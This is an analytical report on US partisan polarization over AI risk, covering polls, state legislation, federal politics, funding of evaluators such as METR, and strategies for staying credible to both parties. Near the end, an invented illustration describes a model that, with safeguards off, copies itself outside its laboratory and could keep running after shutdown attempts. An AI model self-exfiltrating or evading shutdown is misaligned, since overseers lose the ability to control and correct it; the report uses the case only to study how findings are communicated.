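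| Belief about the danger | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten human existence | YouGov, August 2023 | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
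| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to endanger humanity might call its overall effect neutral and its risks very serious. The "very serious" row also depends on how strongly people feel, so it leaves out any Republican who called the risks "somewhat serious".

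YouGov asked one question about danger in both 2023 and 2026, but its published comparison is by ideology instead of party. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap opened because liberals became more worried. The climate gap grew in the same way between 1997 and 2007, when most of the change was among Democrats.

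Answers to the question about pace suggest the opposite. YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast in early May 2026, and 71% and 66% did about three weeks later. AP-NORC's September figure for Democrats is similar, but its figure for Republicans is 12 to 14 points lower. The Republican difference could be the effect of a party cue, since Trump had spent part of September attacking "doomers" and opposing a slowdown, or it could come from comparing different pollsters.

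People's views on the pace of AI development are an awkward measure of how dangerous they think AI is, because those views depend partly on what they think would happen if development slowed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A Republican may think AI is dangerous and still say its pace is about right, because they think a Chinese lead would be worse.

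The size of the party gap also depends on the kind of harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points on jobs and nine on privacy. It was widest on the harm closest to climate change, an issue that already divided the parties. Annenberg did not ask about loss of control over AI.

### What voters want done

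About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in each party, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. The parties also agreed about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

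Respondents can easily agree on a goal, so questions about particular remedies are a better test of party division. In October, Reuters and Ipsos asked registered voters about regulation and data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. A Taiwanese account, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the results by party. The table compares them with Annenberg's summer survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

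| Preferred policy | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict regulation of AI | Rutgers, July 2026 | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has regulated too little | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 |

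Most Republicans wanted more AI regulation in every survey that asked. By contrast, 6% of Republicans support a higher petrol tax as climate policy. Republican support for AI regulation makes solution aversion less likely, since people who favour a remedy have no reason to avoid it by doubting the problem. But Republicans object to some remedies. In a May poll, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. If an international treaty became the main proposal for reducing AI risk, as it did for climate change, Republicans would have more reason to doubt the risk.

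Fear of China did not always divide the parties this way. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to regulate strictly and perhaps let a country like China take the lead. Among Republicans, 48% said limited regulation was riskier, as did 42% of Democrats.

Between Annenberg's March and July surveys, opposition to building a data centre nearby rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Democrats were still more opposed, but Republicans in July were almost as likely to object as Democrats had been in March. Party may have mattered so little to the change because people can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bill without relying on politicians.

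These opinions are not very firm. Annenberg interviewed nearly the same people both times, and the correlation between their two answers on data centres was only 0.55 (1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position). Either party's leaders could probably still change many people's minds.

### Which party voters trust

Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). The difference was within the margin of error, but Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration. A Fox News poll in April had Democrats ahead on AI by 51% to 46%, also within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026).

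Polls that let people reject both parties show that these leads mean little. In AP-NORC's survey, 23% preferred Democrats on AI, 21% preferred Republicans and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. An NBC News poll in March got almost the same result (The Greek Courier, 2026), and fewer people chose a party on AI than on any other issue in the poll.

Many Republicans seem to have noticed that Trump puts AI innovation ahead of safety, but they have been slow to adopt that view themselves. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. More of them thought he put innovation first than thought he put safety first, yet 73% preferred safety themselves.

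### What divided state legislators

Voter polls cannot show what happens when politicians have to vote on a bill. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, before most politicians had an official position on AI. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 replied.

The two parties' legislators agreed on general questions. About 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about the government's role, with formal regulation appealing to 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. They also disagreed about subjects their parties already fought over. On autonomous weapons, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks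 outweighed the benefits. The parties differed little on self-driving cars, where 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought so.

Only about 2% of legislators replied to the survey, and roughly 43 of the respondents were Democrats. By a rough calculation, the survey could miss a party gap of up to 18 points. It is good evidence of the disagreement over weapons, but there may still have been moderate differences where Jacobson and colleagues found no significant ones.

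They also followed the debates and votes on bills that became law in three states.

| Law | What it did | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell job applicants, and get their consent, before AI analysed video interviews | Both parties in favour |
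| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers report applicants' race if AI alone chose whom to interview in person | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues drew on earlier research about policymaking to examine the survey and these cases for four triggers, which are features of a debate that can set the parties against each other. One trigger is how the problem is defined. The Idaho bill's supporters first presented it as a remedy for racial bias, and it narrowly got out of committee. They then dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased and argued that nobody should be jailed on the advice of a secret formula. The Republican-dominated legislature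 passed that version with no votes against.

Party conflict also depends on what a law requires. Illinois Republicans accepted a duty to inform applicants, but two years later some rejected a duty to collect racial statistics, even though the law set no penalty for ignoring it.

The groups that take part in a debate can also divide a legislature. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the first Colorado bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academic testified. In the facial recognition debate, six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Business does not always push Republicans against regulation, though. Bail bond companies stood to lose customers to Idaho's software, and their trade association helped write the bill.

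The last trigger is the policy area in which legislators place an issue. Business and consumer groups had long fought over insurance. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it did not become a simple argument about crime.

The triggers are plausible, but several changed at once, so the cases cannot show how much each matters. Colorado's two bills differed in subject, witnesses and whether they restricted companies or the state. All five measures became law, so the study leaves out bills that failed because of party conflict. None concerned loss of control. Jacobson and colleagues warn that the early agreement may have been shallow, since some Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and some Republicans accepted them to prevent stronger ones.

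### Signs of a split in Washington

All four triggers have appeared in national politics since 2025. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to test advanced models. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety". That June the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name redefined the problem more than it changed the institute's work. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 gave the centre the job of examining leading models for national security risks, and also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

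In the same month Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral. The order addressed political bias, which is a separate problem from whether humans can control a model. In February 2026 Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI risk, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Republican voters could take this as a cue to distrust everything else Anthropic said, including its warnings about AI risk.

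Republican leaders have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort, partly to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices. Senators had different reasons for voting this way, as they did in the 95–0 vote on climate treaties in 1997, so the vote is weak evidence of what they think about AI's dangers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

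### Divisions inside both parties

Other Republicans have taken the opposite side. In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal testing, including for loss of control. The next month, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. By October 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders were both demanding federal action, but Congress had passed no law regulating AI, 蕃新聞 reported.

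Democrats are no more united. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it. He signed a milder law a year later. In September 2026 Rothschild described Democrats as "all over the map" on AI.

AI companies and investors have spent money on both parties. The political group Leading the Future, which opposes a patchwork of state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours more regulation and is led by two former congressmen, one Republican and one Democratic. Both groups support candidates from either party, which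 gives politicians on each side a reason to disagree with their own colleagues. However, Brockman also gave $25 million to a group that backs Trump.

Trump's own message changed in September. Around 14 September he was angrily attacking AI doomers online, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The companies promised to follow safety principles and accept independent audits, though 蕃新聞 notes that the agreement set no consequences for breaking these promises. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that began the day after the signing, a third of Republicans still thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

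Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Data centres had been prominent in the campaign, so the result is hard to read as voters' judgement on the risk of losing control of AI. The White House has kept the accord going since the election. On 3 December it said that six companies, including Anthropic, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). A Republican administration was therefore asking for safety checks on Anthropic, which its president had called radical left ten months earlier.

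### Which stage this resembles

Among politicians, the party divide over AI risk most resembles the one over climate change in 1992. George H. W. Bush kept binding limits out of the UN climate convention and then signed it, much as Trump resisted an AI slowdown and then signed an accord without penalties. In 1992, both parties had members who wanted more action on climate, and neither had made belief in the danger a test of loyalty. No Democrat is yet as closely tied to AI risk as Al Gore became to climate change.

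Voters are further apart on AI than they were on climate change at a similar stage. In 1997, the two parties' voters were only four percentage points apart on whether warming had begun, and the gap did not reach 24 points until 2007. They are already 24 points apart on whether AI's risks are very serious. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but voters seem to be dividing while politicians still send mixed messages, which is closer to what happened with vaccines than with climate change.

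The vaccine history also suggests why the party more worried about AI changed. Republicans were more concerned under Biden, the parties were equally concerned five months after Trump returned, and Democrats were more concerned by late 2026. Trust in the CDC also depended on who ran it. If people are partly judging whether the government will handle AI well, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, unlike the climate gap, which stayed wide under both Trump and Biden.

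University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) concludes that AI is not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Disputes over climate change and COVID-19 may therefore leave the parties divided over whether to trust AI researchers, even if nobody tries to make AI a partisan issue.

The comparison with climate change fails in two ways. Scientists agree about what is warming the planet, but AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so a party gap on that question does not show which side is mistaken. Also, many fossil fuel companies paid to cast doubt on the danger of their product, whereas leaders of some AI companies have publicly warned about theirs and asked for a slowdown. A Republican who distrusts professors can therefore hear the same warning from a chief executive.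 But in October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it, and anyone who believes him has a reason to discount that warning too.

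## Whether and how AI risk research can stay credible to both parties

People who work on AI risk often advise one another to avoid a party label. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI risk research needs support that survives changes of government.
2. A party label would cost it that support.
3. Researchers' conduct affects whether the label sticks.
4. The precautions cost less than they save.

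The premise about researchers' conduct has the weakest evidence behind it, and the one about costs is true of some precautions but not others.

### Support that survives an election

Private donors pay for much of AI risk research, so it may seem able to do without the government. Manifund, a charitable funding site, calls the foundation Coefficient Giving the biggest funder by far and records 189 grants, worth $324.3 million, from the foundation's AI fund in 2025. Some researchers also expect dangerous systems within a few years, so they care less about who governs in the 2030s.

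Donors cannot make a company open its models to inspection. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority over it held by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. A legal right of access would need an act of Congress. Republican support matters more if the danger is close, because Trump is president until January 2029 and Congress can override his veto only with two-thirds of both chambers.

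Support from one government can be lost under the next. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts President Biden's 2023 order on AI among the successes of safety advocates who worked inside government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal testing institute remained, but under a new name.

### What a label would cost

Climate policy advanced despite party division. The Inflation Reduction Act passed in 2022 with no Republican votes, and solar panels and batteries kept getting cheaper whoever was in power. In July 2025, Republicans passed a law ending many of the act's tax credits ahead of schedule. The wind farms and factories that companies had already built remained, but an AI risk research team that loses its staff and its access to models leaves much less behind. Countries can also make up for some lost years on climate by cutting emissions faster later,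 but it may not be possible to make up for lost years of AI risk research after people lose control of an AI system.

garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that when a partisan politician takes up a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause looks no worse. One of the post's examples is Trump's retreat on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism. In another, right-wing social media users agreed with Bernie Sanders when he came out against Flock surveillance cameras. Polls suggest that fear of AI is popular enough for this to apply. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cite one in which 17% of Trump's voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

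These examples concern things people can judge for themselves, such as prices and the cameras on their street. Loss of control over AI is harder to see, so voters depend more on what politicians tell them. Public support can also fade, as Republican support for school vaccine requirements did. And a popular cause does not protect obscure research, since scientists studying vaccine hesitancy still lost their grants.

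The post's advice is less risky than its title suggests because it includes funding right-wing groups that worry about AI, and a cause with vocal supporters in both parties is not identified with either one.

### Who decides whether the label sticks

Politicians and companies may decide which party takes up a risk as its cause, whatever researchers do. Genetically modified crops stayed out of party conflict largely because both parties needed farmers' votes, and plant scientists' discretion had little to do with it.

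The attacks on AI safety in September 2026 also support this objection. Their main target was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. The movement has funded and staffed much of AI safety. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes how the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

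*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 Twitter posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling AI safety "woke" or effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after 8 September, when an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, AI investors or the industry's political groups, but some had no known link to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston chose accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so his data cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry.

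People in the field have given critics some things to attack. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that some have argued for open borders. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) uses the open-borders views of METR's chief executive against METR, although those views have nothing to do with testing AI models. Political spending is another target. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that groups favouring AI safety rules or opposing the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side.

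Even if METR's chief executive had never written about borders, the foundation would still have objected to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. It would only have had one less argument. Careful conduct by researchers therefore probably has a small effect on voters, much as journals' endorsements of Biden explain little of Republicans' loss of confidence in scientists. It may matter more to congressional staff and officials, who deal with researchers directly.

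### What the precautions cost

Trying to appear neutral can weaken a true warning, as it did when newspapers balanced climate scientists against a few critics. AI researchers who think a catastrophe is likely could mislead people in the same way if they write only that more study is needed.

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans believe a blunt warning, and everyone who believes it thinks the problem is urgent. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans believe a softer version, but half of those who believe it think the problem can wait. If the parties are the same size, the blunt warning convinces 60% of people that the problem is urgent, and the softer one convinces only 35%.

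This is a good argument against softening a finding, but it doesn't apply to every precaution. A researcher who stops posting about abortion gives up a chance to influence that debate, but the warning about AI stays just as clear. A researcher who keeps quiet about a policy they think necessary gives up far more. The premise that precautions prevent more harm than they cause is therefore plausible for silence on unrelated subjects and for open methods, but doubtful for silence about remedies.

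### Who pays for the research

Companies that build AI pay for much of the research on its dangers, mostly by employing the researchers. For AI research as a whole, estimates of industry involvement depend on what people count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 9% of papers at top AI conferences in 2022 had industry funding, and that public and non-profit institutions were the main funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three papers on language processing. A count of grants misses research by a company's own employees, who don't need grants.

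A few donors outside the companies have a lot of influence. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some laboratories receive money from both donors and AI companies. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI names Coefficient Giving among its main supporters, along with a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

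Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up supposedly independent evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and Bak-Coleman suspects that many would. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

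Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports criticism of METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The criticism is that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to test their models.

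METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also no longer takes donations from employees of the leading companies. In an earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said the organization was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of its funding.

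Nobody has shown that METR softened a result to please a company. In October 2026 it published a review that called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although its best guess was that the risk was low. But ties to companies could still lead evaluators to understate danger, because they depend on those companies for access. Ties to donors who fear a catastrophe could lead them to overstate it, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

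Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year, so one client's fee hardly makes it dependent, but the arrangement still looks bad.

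People who are sceptical of regulation have conflicts of interest too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a widely read policy article for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. Most of these ties were public knowledge, but a legislator reading the article might not have known about them.

Government money can disappear after an election, and the Foundation for Freedom Online treats federal funding itself as a reason for suspicion. Every source of money gives some readers a reason to doubt the results, so an evaluator probably does best with several unrelated funders, so that it could keep operating if any one of them withdrew.

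### Disagreement among experts

Experts disagree far more about catastrophe from AI than climate scientists do about the cause of warming. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discussed their differences. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

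To find the source of such disagreements, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of Lex Fridman's podcast guests into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the guests disagreed about what AI will be able to do and whether people could recover from a failure, but seldom about what AI can do now. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but their disagreements suggest that a researcher can report what a model did in a test without taking sides in the larger argument. Many experts reject a forecast such as a 20% chance of catastrophe, and anyone who claimed a consensus on it would risk damaging trust in experts, as the *Lancet* letter on the origin of COVID-19 did.

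A different dispute, between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", already has political overtones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Other researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*).

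Ethics researchers accuse the safety camp of being a narrow group of well-off, highly educated white men whose warnings serve AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Some trace the camp's ideas to eugenics. Safety researchers reply that this unfairly lumps together different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They also accuse ethics researchers of dismissing the danger with insults instead of arguments, and some have called the ethics camp's concerns politically one-sided. Ethics researchers answer that they study serious harm to real people, and that companies have punished some of them for raising it. Bristow and colleagues stress that many researchers fit neither description, and that both camps distrust the companies and want regulation.

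American voters associate bias and inequality with Democrats, and Trump's order against "woke AI" directly attacked work on these subjects. If safety researchers disowned ethics research to win over Republicans, that would be a partisan act, and it would confirm the charge that the safety camp doesn't care about discrimination. But if safety and ethics researchers merged into one campaign, Republicans would have more reason to treat loss of control as another Democratic cause. The least risky course is for the two groups to cooperate on shared questions, such as whether companies test their products honestly, and to publish separately on the rest.

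### Testing the proposals

Researchers could report findings separately from remedies, which should reduce solution aversion, but only if readers don't already have a remedy in mind. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and named METR as an example of an evaluator that could check whether companies kept their promises. Johnston thinks the essay probably prompted the attacks on METR, so METR may have become tied to a remedy that someone else proposed. Reporting findings separately doesn't weaken the warning, provided that researchers still publish their recommendations somewhere.

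Another proposal is to recommend policies that both parties could accept. Most Republicans already want stricter rules for AI, but many dislike coordinating them with other countries. Federal testing before release and better protection against foreign theft of models should therefore provoke less doubt than a treaty would. Preparing society for advanced AI in case its development isn't stopped should also meet less doubt, for example by protecting hospitals and power grids from automated attacks. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, argues that the AI safety field should not repeat climate activists' mistake of treating such adaptation as surrender. But acceptance may not last, since Republicans turned against tradable pollution permits after voting for them in 1990. And researchers who believe that only a halt would prevent disaster would mislead people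 by recommending something milder.

Researchers could also rely on messengers each side trusts, whom Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators". AI risk has more of them than climate change does, including Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon on the right. Company executives may be useful too, since Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of voters thought the executives were telling the truth about real dangers. But experiments with such messengers had mixed results, and few messengers have as much influence as a president who calls the danger a hoax. A messenger who exaggerates a result can also damage the credibility of the researchers who produced it.

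The evidence for staying out of unrelated causes is better. In the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, a single political post could reduce a scientist's credibility with the other side. Staying silent doesn't erase old posts, and people may guess a researcher's politics anyway, but researchers give up little by staying silent.

It is hard to decide which causes are unrelated to AI risk. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and 27% about AI going rogue, and suggests that everyday worries are the best way to get people to care. Those worries can also bring in partisan arguments. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would bring in people who badly misunderstand the situation. He gave data centres' water use as an example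 of a subject on which the two sides struggle to agree. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US would welcome anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reason, but also wants to avoid climate change's fate "at all costs". A campaign can take that risk more easily than a research institute, which gains less from having many supporters.

Publishing one's methods, as well as results that count against one's own position, should raise trust in the source. METR published such a result in 2025, when it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work with the AI tools of the time, although they had expected to be faster. Evaluators can be more convincing if they announce before a test what result would reassure them. But they don't fully control what they publish. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools in October and kept the power to require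 redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a dangerous ability could help criminals, but it also stops sceptical readers from checking the redacted evidence.

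Koçak and colleagues note that earlier joint studies with critics took months and produced little agreement. In climate science, Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the temperature records, led a new analysis in 2011, partly funded by a Charles Koch foundation. It confirmed that the land had warmed by about as much as other scientists thought. Anthony Watts, a prominent sceptical blogger, had promised to accept whatever the team found, but he rejected the result.

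Joint studies can still help onlookers by showing them what both sides accept. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how the people who wrote two rival AI forecasts met and found that they agreed on quite a lot. But whether both parties trust a joint study depends partly on which critics take part. Two experts who disagree about AI but come from the same donor network would do little to reassure a Republican senator or Bak-Coleman.

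### One test result, reported in two ways

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, researchers switch off a new model's safeguards and test whether it can copy itself to a computer outside the laboratory. It succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, while the previous model never succeeded.

If the researchers were campaigning, they would announce that the model can escape human control, blame the president for ignoring the danger, and demand an international treaty to halt AI development.

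In a plain version, the researchers give the numbers for both models, explain that the safeguards were off, and say that a copy of a model could keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. They publish the success rate they had decided in advance to treat as reassuring, and disclose that the company gave them free access. In a separate document, they compare several remedies, including a halt, and say which ones they think would fail.

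| Mechanism | Republican readers | Democratic readers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-protective cognition | Resist the campaigning version because accepting it means siding against their president; have less reason to resist the plain one | Accept the campaigning version easily, perhaps too easily; examine the plain one more carefully |
| Solution aversion | Doubt the result more when it comes with a treaty | Differ little between versions, unless they dislike one of the remedies |
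| Trust in the source | Dismiss the campaigners as activists; give the plain version more weight | Trust both, but may worry about the company's free access |
| Party cues | Follow Republican leaders' reaction to either version | Follow Democratic leaders' reaction to either version |

Bayes' rule shows how much the difference could matter if trust were the only factor. Suppose a Republican reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has this ability, and a Democratic reader thinks 50%. The next table shows how often each expects the researchers to announce the result if it is true and if it is false, and what each believes after reading.

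| Reader and version | Expected if true | Expected if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, campaigning | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Republican, plain | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| Democrat, campaigning | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Democrat, plain | 90% | 20% | 82% |

The plain version leaves both readers more convinced, with a gap of 26 points between them instead of 36. The gap is still wider than the 20 points they started with, because the Democrat trusts the researchers more. Careful reporting can therefore persuade people in both parties without narrowing the gap between them.

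Party cues could undo most of this. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, a September column in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Doescher (2026) wrote that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind AI company leaders who wanted regulation and a slowdown. If a similar column persuaded the Republican reader that these researchers would raise a false alarm 80% of the time, the plain version would leave that reader's belief at 33%, about the same as the campaigning version would. Researchers cannot prevent such a column, but they can explain the result to Republican staff in Congress before one appears.
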